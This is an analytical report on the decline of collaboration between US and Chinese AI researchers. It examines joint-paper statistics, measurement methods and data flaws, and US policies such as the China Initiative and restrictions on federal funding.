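# The decline of contact between US and Chinese AI researchers

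## What is research contact, and how did the two countries become so closely linked in AI?

Researchers in the United States and China write more papers on artificial intelligence (AI) than researchers in any other two countries. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that the two countries produced about 43% of the world's AI papers from 2000 to 2021. For most of that time, the two groups of researchers grew closer. Many Chinese students attended American graduate schools, American companies ran laboratories in Beijing, and people from both countries wrote papers together and met at the same conferences. Since around 2019, much of this contact has become rarer or more difficult, and people disagree about how much has been lost, what caused the decline and how much it matters.

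Research contact means any channel through which researchers in the two countries learn directly from each other, with someone at the other end who can answer questions. Much learning also happens without contact. An engineer in Hangzhou can read an American paper the day it appears online, and an engineer in Seattle can download and study a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and test).

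### What the channels carry

The easiest form of contact to count is the joint paper, which has at least one author at an American institution and at least one at a Chinese one. Anyone can read the published paper, so any extra benefit to the co-authors comes from the months before publication, when they share code and data and learn what failed. Little of this usually appears in the paper.

Study and work abroad pass on more knowledge and create more ties than briefer contact, because they last. A doctoral student spends years in a laboratory, picks up unwritten know-how (tacit knowledge) and gets to know people, some of whom become co-authors long afterwards. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI researchers who had moved between the two countries with similar researchers who had not, matching them on career age, output and citations. Among researchers in China, those who had come from the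 United States had US-based co-authors on about 54% of their later papers, against under 3% for the rest. Among researchers in the United States, those who had come from China had China-based co-authors on 42%, against 1.5% for the rest. Part of this gap arises because people who change jobs are still finishing papers with their old group. But leftover papers can hardly explain why researchers who moved to the United States wrote with colleagues in China more often over time, on 45% of their papers just after the move and 51% a decade later. For those who moved to China, the rate of writing with US colleagues fell from 57% to about 36%. The comparison also leaves out anyone who moved before publishing a first paper, which must include many students.

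Visits are shorter and mostly let people see how big a team is, what equipment it has, and which problems its best people work on. They can also start friendships that later lead to contact through one of the other channels.

Experts from both countries also meet in unofficial dialogues, often called track two, where they don't speak for their governments. Participants can float ideas that an official could not and get a sense of which of the other side's worries are sincere, but nothing they agree on is binding. Officials have begun to build their own channel. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents, with an AI dialogue to follow in November. This channel is between governments and may or may not bring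 researchers together.

### Why AI runs on conferences

In most sciences, such as biology and physics, researchers publish career-making papers in journals and use conferences to discuss them. In computer science, including AI, the leading conferences are themselves the prestigious place to publish. Researchers submit full papers by a fixed deadline, a panel of reviewers accepts a minority of them, and the authors present their work in person. The papers may never appear in a journal. In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson examined citations to more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers, and concluded that computer science values conferences more highly than other disciplines do.

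Speed is a large part of the reason. Barak (2016), in *Computer Science should stay young*, estimated that the papers one conference chair handled in six months would have taken decades at a journal, where an editor has to chase reviewers afresh for every submission. Conferences also change their reviewing panels each time and include junior researchers who are close to current work. Barak also argued that a talk conveys the main ideas better than the paper does, and that the paper becomes crucial only for someone who needs all the details. Barak is a theorist describing personal experience, and other fields may differ. If this holds for AI too, a researcher who can only read the proceedings at home gets less out of a conference than one who attends, even though the papers are free online.

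Three conferences matter most for what follows. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the largest and meets every December. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, meets in the summer and covers the full range of methods for getting computers to learn from data. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, began only in 2013 and grew alongside deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI.

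The 2025 NeurIPS in San Diego gives an idea of how mixed these meetings are. About 25,000 people came, more than six times the figure for 2015, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors of accepted papers. Google came second, with Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences behind it. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had a recruiting booth where staff spoke English and Chinese, and several other Chinese firms were there to hire graduates of American universities. So the conference is a job market as well, and a place to find out who is hiring for what. (A ranking of authors' affiliations does not reveal which of those authors actually travelled to San Diego.)

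### How the links grew

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology, the first major agreement between the two governments. The US government wanted ties with China partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The text, in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), lists several forms of research contact. Article 3 covers exchanges of scientists and students, exchanges of information, joint research, and joint courses and conferences. In Article 4, the governments agreed to encourage contacts between universities as well as between their own agencies.

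The exchange of people was lopsided from the start. *Visit of Vice Premier Deng of China United States Letter Implementing Understandings* (Press 1979), a letter from Carter's science adviser, annexes an understanding on students that the two sides had reached in October 1978. China wanted to send 500 to 700 students and scholars in the first academic year, while the United States wanted to send 10 students in January 1979 and 50 by September. Four decades later the imbalance was far larger. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 at 124,350, about a quarter of all international graduate students there, against a reported 469 Americans studying in China. Most of what Americans have learned in person about Chinese laboratories has therefore probably come from Chinese people who moved to the United States, and very little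 from Americans who went to China.

The number of Chinese students in the United States has since fallen from a peak of about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 254,000 in 2025–26, according to the overseas-Chinese news service 中国侨网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). The fall was much steeper among undergraduates than among the graduate students who do research. Undergraduate numbers fell by almost half over those six years, from about 148,000 to 75,000, while graduate numbers fell 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,000, as the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 reported in *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). Neither set of figures counts AI students separately.

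Companies also linked the two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, four researchers there published the residual network, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Most large models today still use its central idea. Chinese companies later opened offices in the United States, and ByteDance now has offices in San Jose and Seattle. People also moved between the two countries for work. KrASIA cites Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

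The two research communities became close mainly because so many people had trained or worked in both. Joint papers came later and were never more than a small fraction of either country's output in AI. AlShebli and colleagues found that there were fewer than 1,000 a year in AI before 2010 and that the number rose over the following decade. Across all fields, papers with authors in both countries increased at double-digit annual rates from 2005 to 2017, and by the end of that period more than a fifth of all American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one, according to Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. No other pair of countries worked together on that scale.

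### What the 2024 renewal left out

The 1979 agreement ran for five years at a time, and the two governments kept extending it. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, relations were much worse, and the governments gave themselves more time with six-month extensions. They let the agreement lapse on 27 August 2024, then signed a protocol on 13 December that extended it for five more years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) shows that China's science ministry dated the extension from 27 August, so there was no gap on paper.

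The renewed agreement is much narrower. The US State Department said it covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that a department official also described it as limited to cooperation between the two governments. Earlier versions had explicitly covered universities and students, and people had read them as encouraging work in every field, including the social sciences and humanities. The new one covers only the hard sciences, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

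Professors never needed the agreement to write papers with colleagues in Beijing, and the narrower version does not forbid it. Simon and Wagner hold that the agreement always formally governed only government work, and that its value to everyone else lay in setting a tone. According to CSIS, the US government thought the old text governed its own projects, while the Chinese government took it as support for scientific cooperation in general. If that is right, the loss of political cover would mostly affect researchers in China. When the CSIS analysis appeared, it was still unclear whether the narrowing had changed anything in practice.

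American negotiators also obtained an annex on sharing data and a clause under which neither side should arbitrarily detain or harass participants in the cooperation or bar them from leaving the country. CSIS presents a promise of prompt entry and exit for visiting personnel as part of the same change, but those words are already in Article 7 of the 1979 text.

None of this satisfied the agreement's critics. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the outgoing Biden administration of constraining its successor, as McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The older complaint is that China benefited more from the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, American patent officials in 2017 identified over 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under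 the agreement, which China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. Supporters answer that American scientists gained access to large groups of patients and long-running health studies, and some protection while working in China. These arguments concern all of science and draw mostly on examples from medicine and energy, so they apply only partly to AI.

### Nationality and affiliation

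Studies of joint papers sort authors by where they work. A Chinese citizen at Stanford who writes with a colleague at Tsinghua makes a joint paper. Two Chinese citizens at Stanford who write together do not: theirs is an American paper like any other. The sorting goes by the location of the institution, too, and not by who owns it. A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as China-based in the data of AlShebli and colleagues, so a paper with a Microsoft colleague near Seattle would be a US–China collaboration inside one American firm, provided that one of the two was its last author. (They assign each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and miss collaborations led from a third country.)

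Counts of joint papers mostly leave out the largest link between the two countries, which is the Chinese-trained researchers who work in the United States. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US organisations and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still in the United States and ten had returned to China. The papers those 87 write with American colleagues do not count as joint papers. If one of them takes a job in Beijing and keeps working with the old group, the number of joint papers rises even though a Chinese researcher has left the United States.

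Citizenship is hard to measure because papers do not state it. AlShebli and colleagues ran researchers' names through a classifier and estimated that 99% of those who moved from China to the United States, and 96% of those who moved the other way, had Asian ancestry. Names don't show citizenship, though, and some of these people are surely American citizens. Governments mostly regulate individuals, and visa officers check their citizenship, but joint papers are counted by the researchers' addresses. A rule can therefore make life much harder for Chinese researchers in America without changing the number of joint papers, at least for a while.

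All this makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether contact has fallen, why it fell, and whether the fall matters. Answering one does little to settle the others, as the student figures show. The number of students fell by a known amount, but the cause is much less certain. American universities asked in 2026 about the decline in international students generally blamed competition from other countries, US visa and entry rules, and the cost of a degree, 中国侨网 reported. For joint papers, the possible causes also include the pandemic and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and also investigated academics. Simon and Wagner think the fall matters because the United States is losing track of what a scientific equal is doing. Someone who thinks China was gaining more from the exchange could accept all the same figures,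 blame Washington for the entire fall, and still welcome it.

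## How far have joint AI papers fallen?

By most counts, the number of AI papers written jointly by researchers in the United States and China was still rising in 2021. But these papers were a shrinking share of what Chinese researchers published, and their number had fallen increasingly far below what one would expect given how much both countries collaborate with others. The evidence for the years since 2021 is thinner. It points to a decline across advanced technologies as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the number of joint AI papers has dropped or only stopped growing.

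*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) gives an example of why it matters to compare joint papers with a country's total international collaborations. In 2021, researchers in Tunisia wrote 52 AI papers with colleagues in France, and researchers in Italy wrote 198. But those 52 papers were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations in AI, while the 198 were only about 5% of Italy's, so France was a far more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

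### The number of papers

Gallo and colleagues studied 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 listed in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications. In their data, the United States and China have produced more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has risen steadily since the 1990s. Citations between US and Chinese papers rose in the same way.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, used a smaller, more selective collection of 496,577 papers, also up to 2021, from 41 conferences and 139 journals that specialise in AI. They too found a steady rise in joint papers. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because their data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, the discontinued database from which OpenAlex grew. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, cites a database with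 64,325 joint US-Chinese AI papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times the number for the United States and Britain, the next most prolific pair.

The figure for 2021 looked worse when it first came out. eMarketer's *Collaborations falter as US, China compete for AI dominance* reported that the two countries wrote about 9,660 joint AI papers that year, down from over 10,000 in 2020, using data from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the Index, described a slight decline from a peak in 2019. Raymond Perrault, who helps lead the Index, couldn't tell whether the dip came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or something more lasting. Joint papers between most other pairs of countries also dipped slightly, which fits a lag or the pandemic better than a dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

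The next edition of the Index, published in 2023, showed no fall in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this edition joint papers grew about fourfold from 2010 to 2021, with a rise of 2.1% in the last year, the smallest since 2010. The fall probably became a rise because papers were added to the database late, though a change of method could also explain it. Either way, a drop of a few per cent in the most recent year of such a series means very little.

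AI seemed to be an exception to a wider fall in joint US–China papers. Analysts working for the Japanese government found that these papers fell by 5% across all fields in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, while international papers overall rose by 7%. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University checked its own data on AI and found a rise of about 3%. ETO warned that its sources might not match the Japanese ones exactly. It also noted that collaboration was growing more slowly than before while the field boomed, so joint papers were a shrinking share of AI research even as their number rose.

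### The share of output

Zhou and colleagues found that American researchers were writing a growing share of their AI papers with co-authors in China, while the share of Chinese researchers' AI papers written with Americans had fallen slightly since 2017. Both shares count the same joint papers but divide them by each country's own total. China overtook the United States in AI papers in 2018, and when Chinese output grows faster than joint work, the Chinese share falls even if no researcher drops an American partner.

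The same arithmetic shows up across all of science. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* described an analysis by the publisher Springer Nature, which used InCites, a tool for studying the papers in the Web of Science database. In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers, or roughly 110,000, had a foreign co-author. By 2023 that share had dropped by 7.2 while China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000. Papers with American co-authors accounted for most of the drop: their share of China's output fell by 6.4 from its peak in 2017, the largest decline for any partner country. The article prints both falls as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because a fall of 6.4% in one part of the total could not explain most of a 7.2% fall in the whole. On that reading China still had about 147,000 international papers in 2023, a third more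 than in the year when the share peaked. (The number did dip in 2022, for the first time since 2013.)

The internationally co-authored share of China's papers has also fallen in fields that are of little concern to governments. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) compares 20 fields in the Scopus database and finds that the share fell in every one between 2018 and 2022. It fell least in engineering, by 2.7 percentage points, and by 17.3 points in psychology, which has little military sensitivity. The study attributes much of the decline to the growth of research inside China.

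One way round the problem is to leave out domestic papers and measure the share of China's international work that involves Americans. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra, did this for more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that US scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than one in four by 2025. Growth in purely Chinese research can't explain that fall. However, the figures cover far more than AI, and part of the change comes from new partners. ASPI finds that Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others, have greatly increased their joint work with China.

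China still appears to be the main foreign partner of American AI researchers. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) presents an analysis of AI papers from 2000 to 2024 in Dimensions, another large database, in which China is the strongest collaborator of researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The pattern holds in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China passed Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

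Contact may also be shrinking in some fields of AI and not in others. Li and colleagues compared five fields, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. From 2020 to 2024, links between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration, more than those between any other two countries. The share was highest, at about 15%, in research on the web and information retrieval (search engines and recommendation systems). It was only about 8% in machine learning (papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), where the United States had closer links with Britain and Germany.

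Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the two governments have reduced joint work in machine learning. Their evidence is that international collaboration of every kind fell sharply in that field after 2019. From 2020 to 2024, only about 5% of co-author pairs linked researchers in different countries, but that figure covers a single period and can't show a fall on its own.

The drop itself is also open to doubt. In the same data, the share of machine-learning papers with a company involved fell to 11.4% while Google, Microsoft and many others were publishing heavily at these conferences. Both figures would have dropped if the database had lost many authors' affiliations. This explanation is a guess, but the data do have gaps of this kind.

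### The number against expectation

Another weakness of shares is that the American and Chinese shares can move in opposite directions, as Zhou and colleagues found. Gallo and colleagues wanted a single figure for the pair, so they calculated an expected number of joint papers. This is how many papers the two countries would write together if each kept its overall level of international collaboration but had no preference among partners.

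1. For each year, they drew a network in which every country is a point and every pair of countries that wrote papers together has a link. The weight of the link is the number of joint papers.
2. They noted two facts about each country: how many partner countries it had, and how many international collaborations in total.
3. They had a computer generate 500 random networks for that year. On average across the 500, each country keeps its real number of partners and its real total. Everything else about who works with whom is as random as the mathematics allows, which is why the method goes by the name of maximum entropy.
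4. They averaged the US–China link over the 500 networks. That average is the expected number.

They repeated the procedure for citations, adding up those that ran in each direction.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Every joint paper between two countries has two ends, one in each country. Suppose that in some year there are 200,000 ends in the whole world, of which 40,000 are American and 30,000 Chinese. If partners pair off at random, each American end has a 15% chance (30,000 out of 200,000) of meeting a Chinese one. The expected number is then 15% of 40,000, which is 6,000. As a formula:

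expected joint links = (American ends × Chinese ends) ÷ all ends

Suppose the two countries actually produced 5,000. Some years later everything has grown, China most of all.

| Invented example | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All link ends | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| American ends | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Chinese ends | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected joint links | 6,000 | 14,400 |
| Observed joint links | 5,000 | 9,000 |
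| Observed ÷ expected | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Joint links as a share of American ends | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| Joint links as a share of Chinese ends | 16.7% | 10.0% |

The number of joint links rises by 80%, while the ratio to expectation falls from 0.83 to 0.63. Had the later number been 10,500 instead of 9,000, the American share would have gone up a little, to 13.1%, and the Chinese share and the ratio would still have fallen. So the rising American share that Zhou and colleagues report and the widening shortfall that Gallo and colleagues report can both be true. (The example is cruder than the real model in one respect. It lets an American end meet another American end, which the real model forbids, and that makes the expected number too low for large countries.)

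From 2000 to 2021, joint papers and mutual citations between the United States and China both rose, but they fell further and further below the expected numbers. Gallo and colleagues also listed each country's partnerships that were well above expectation for 2017 to 2021, and neither country was on the other's list. The United States had 46 such partnerships, spread over several continents. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or old allies such as Vietnam and Pakistan.

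To measure how far a pair is from expectation, Gallo and colleagues use a z-score:

z = (observed number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the link varies across the 500 random networks. A z-score of 2, the threshold for a strong partnership, means the real number is two standard deviations above the average.

In the random networks, the link between two countries with this many joint papers has a standard deviation about as large as its expected value. (The weights follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is close to its mean when the mean is large.) The shortfalls in the invented example would therefore give scores of roughly −0.2 and −0.4, and two countries that wrote nothing together would still score only about −1. So with this version of the score, a shortfall can never be significant by the usual test of two standard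 deviations. The score does closely follow the proportional gap, though, which kept widening.

Gallo and colleagues knew the spread was wide and tried two stricter methods. The first statistically removes the variation caused by differences in a country's total between random networks. The second starts from the real network and repeatedly swaps partners (A with B and C with D might become A with D and C with B), which leaves every country's total unchanged. Both methods show the US and China moving apart.

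In these versions, however, the spread is narrower and the score has the opposite weakness, because it grows with the number of papers. If the standard deviation is near the square root of the expected number, as is typical when many independent pairings add up, a pair that stayed at 83% of expectation would go from about −13 to −20 between the two years of the example, even if the partners avoided each other no more strongly than before. The finding that the expected number grew faster than the actual one is therefore better evidence.

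Gallo and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a sign that the two countries are holding back, but their own results leave room for other explanations. The gap had been widening since the 2000s, long before either government treated joint AI research as a danger. Most of the largest producers of AI research were also moving apart from one another, as were the largest ones within Europe, which have no comparable rivalry. Perhaps a country with a big research community has less need to work with other big ones, which the random model doesn't account for. That can't fully explain the shortfall, though, because Britain and Germany, third and fourth in AI papers, moved closer to the United States over the same period.

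Citations also fell below expectation, which is more puzzling than the fall in joint papers because a researcher in Chicago needs no visa and runs no risk by citing a paper from Shanghai. Some of this may come from a difference in subject matter. Zhou and colleagues found that China specialises heavily in computer vision and older statistical methods, while the United States has a wider range, with particular strength in language and robotics. People who work on different problems have less reason to cite each other or write together, whatever their governments are doing. The random model doesn't account for topics, so it would count such a difference as distance between the countries. Whether topics explain much of the gap is an open question that could be tested by running the same model separately within computer vision or language.

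The AI papers that Gallo and colleagues studied end in 2021, although the papers citing them run to 2023. The study therefore doesn't cover joint work in the years of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

### Since 2021

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, come closest to filling that gap. They traced international collaboration through 1.4 million AI papers in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025 and found four phases. Western countries led the network until 2009, and China rose to become a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021, although political tensions were already straining it. Since 2022 the network has been in what they call "strategic bifurcation", a split into two camps. A peak this late is still compatible with the steadily widening shortfall that Gallo and colleagues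 found, because two countries can write more joint papers than ever and still write far fewer than expected. The phases alone don't show how far joint papers have fallen since the peak.

ASPI found that US–China collaboration across its 74 technologies peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, though the United States remains China's largest single partner. Unlike a plain count, ASPI's measure gives a paper by one American and one Chinese author more weight than a paper that also has three German authors. If a growing share of joint papers include third countries, the weighted total can peak while the number of joint papers is still rising.

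ASPI then adjusts for the growth of research, which is considerable, as its collection has five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005. It calls the result collaboration intensity:

intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(US output × Chinese output)

The square root gives the geometric average of the two countries' output, which keeps the larger one from dominating the result. By this measure, US–China collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. Part of this decline comes from the formula, which uses everything the two countries publish, including papers with no foreign author. The boom in research within China therefore lowers intensity, just as it lowers the Chinese share. Gallo and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at international papers. The fall in the weighted total after 2019 doesn't depend on the adjustment and is the firmer of ASPI's two results, but it isn't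 specific to AI.

The most recent figures for AI alone come from a single conference, NeurIPS. In January 2026, the magazine WIRED published a count of joint papers there, which found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Deep View, gives the joint share as about 3%. More exactly, the share fell from 2.98% in 2024 to 2.67% in 2025. There were seven more joint papers in 2025, but the total number of papers grew by 18%, so keeping the same share would have required about 158 joint papers.

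The difference WIRED found, 0.31 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. If every paper had the same 2.81% chance of being a joint one, which is the share for both years together, the difference between the years would have a standard error of about 0.34 points. A gap of at least 0.31 points would then appear roughly one time in three. But there are too few joint papers to show that the share held steady. The data are consistent with a real change anywhere from a rise of about 0.35 points to a fall of nearly a full point, which would be about a third of all joint papers.

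The number of joint papers at the field's largest conference did not collapse between 2024 and 2025, but data from those two years can't show what happened between 2019 and 2024, when most of any decline should have taken place. WIRED's analysis also showed how much the two sides learn from each other without writing papers together. According to The Deep View, Meta's Llama models were central to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in more than 60 papers by US authors. Together, these papers slightly outnumber those with authors from both countries.

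### What the databases miss

There is no agreed list of AI papers. Zhou and colleagues call defining the field a "Herculean task" and count only papers in venues that others have labelled as AI, which leaves out AI research published elsewhere. Gallo and colleagues use a subject label in OpenAlex and find four times as many papers for the same years. Leading conferences like NeurIPS are a small part of a collection that large, so it reflects ordinary AI research more than the work at the top of the field. Contact could be shrinking in one and growing in the other.

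Identifying joint papers also depends on knowing where their authors work, and this information is often missing from the databases. Among the most-cited papers in their study, Li and colleagues list no institution for the first author of BERT, which describes a famous Google language model. They credit another well-known paper, Sentence-BERT, to a firm called Ubiquitous Energy instead of the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab in Darmstadt. Gallo and colleagues dropped papers with no geographical information. Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt (2025) did the same in *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science*. They also rejected arXiv, the website where most AI papers first appear, as a source, partly because its data lack details of authors' affiliations.

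Missing addresses distort the count of joint papers more than the count of other papers. If a database loses one address in ten at random, a paper from a single institution has a 90% chance of still being linked to its country. A paper from one American and one Chinese institution needs both addresses to count as joint, so its chance is only 81%. If a database's address records got worse over time, collaboration would therefore appear to fall even if it hadn't.

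Citation counts have a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper behind today's language models, has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but only 6,466 in OpenAlex, because OpenAlex treats different versions of a paper as separate works. Their own list of most-cited papers, also taken from OpenAlex, gives it 21,210. Errors this large could hide all but a large gap between expected and actual citations between the United States and China, unless they affect all countries about equally, which they may.

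Some changes in the count come from how researchers list their affiliations. Many used to hold posts in both countries and listed both on their papers. In databases that record every address, such as the one used by Gómez-Espés and colleagues, one such author is enough to make a paper count as a US–China collaboration. Scientific American cites an earlier analysis for *Nature* which found that the number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. Some of them will have given up a post, and others may only have stopped mentioning it. Either change would lower the number of joint papers, but only giving up a post would mean a loss of contact. The count also depends on whether Hong Kong is treated as part of China. Gallo and colleagues treat it as separate, so a paper by authors in Boston and Hong Kong isn't a US–China paper in their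 data.

Joint papers also appear in databases long after the researchers start working together. Two people who meet in 2019 may publish in 2021, and the database may take another year to complete its records. A journal paper from 2022 can still reflect a friendship from before the pandemic. If contact fell abruptly around 2020, as travel did, joint papers would decline gradually over several years, and the counts that end in 2021 would include only the start of that decline. AI conferences publish faster than journals, which is one reason to value WIRED's count despite its small numbers.

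Finally, these studies cover only published work. Companies do much of the most advanced AI research and keep a good deal of it secret. If an engineer at OpenAI and one at DeepSeek used to discuss their work at conferences and have since stopped, these figures would not show it. As more of the important work moves inside companies, the number of joint papers becomes a weaker measure of contact among the people who build the most capable models.

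## Did government policy cause the fall in joint papers?

American policy probably caused part of the fall. Several studies have compared researchers who had US–China partnerships before 2018 with similar researchers whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Those with US–China ties did worse afterwards, and their losses began before the pandemic. But none of these studies examines AI separately. Research inside China also grew so fast that joint papers would probably have become a smaller share of it under almost any American policy.

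### What each explanation predicts

Research security policy is only one possible cause of the fall in joint papers. Its rules are meant to stop foreign governments from obtaining sensitive research through collaboration, funding or recruitment. Other possible causes are less travel during the pandemic, Chinese researchers' declining need for foreign partners, and changes in what Chinese institutions reward. Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data.

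| Explanation | When the fall should begin | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| US research security policy | 2018 or 2019, or earlier if hostile rhetoric was enough | Chinese links with the US, not with Europe; researchers with federal funding or Chinese ancestry |
| The pandemic | 2020, with a recovery once travel resumed | New partnerships between any two countries |
| Growth of research in China | Gradually, over many years | The share of Chinese papers with partners from any country; the number need not fall |
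| Career incentives in China | After each change of rules, mainly from 2020 | Papers in international journals and conferences, whoever the partner is |

Yearly totals of joint papers aren't enough to separate the effect of government policy from that of the pandemic. ASPI points out that collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, just after the launch of the China Initiative, and concludes that American policies are working. The Wire China reported in April 2026 that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney had found a peak in the same year for AI. But a 2019 peak would mean that the first lower year was 2020, when the pandemic began. To separate the two effects, a study has to look at which researchers lost partners as well as when.

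### From prosecutions to funding rules

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, with the stated goal of preventing Chinese economic espionage. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 77 cases. Only a small share included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many of the 77 cases were against researchers for taking US federal money without disclosing all their Chinese posts and income.

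The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, had begun its own search for undisclosed foreign ties three months earlier. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90% of the cases concerned China (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*). Some of these scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

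The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in early 2022. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the program had found too little illegal activity to justify the expense and distress. *Pandora's Box* reports that the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions against China had unintentionally created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

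Since then the pressure has come mostly through funding. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to American research. An updated version has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities, are now on it.

Accounts differ on what the list does. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that from fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon may not fund any basic research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. The American Institute of Physics describes a provision that discourages such grants and allows case-by-case waivers. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes a restriction on people who receive support from a listed institution. A professor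 who merely writes a paper with someone at Fudan would lose funding under the first description but perhaps not under the last, and that uncertainty is a reason to avoid such papers.

The Pentagon has also pressured universities directly, ordering 30 of them to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). These reviews ended more than 80 collaborations, according to an October 2026 press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Some universities had already given up joint institutes in China after pressure from the same committee. Georgia Tech announced its withdrawal from one in Shenzhen in 2024, and the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong in 2025.

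The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters more for AI because it funds much of the computer science at American universities. In July 2026 it announced that it would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026), an article in an official Chinese newspaper, says the ban will start in fiscal year 2027 and shut hundreds of Chinese companies and research institutions out of NSF projects. A month later, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) described a further proposal that could sharply restrict federally funded work with China.

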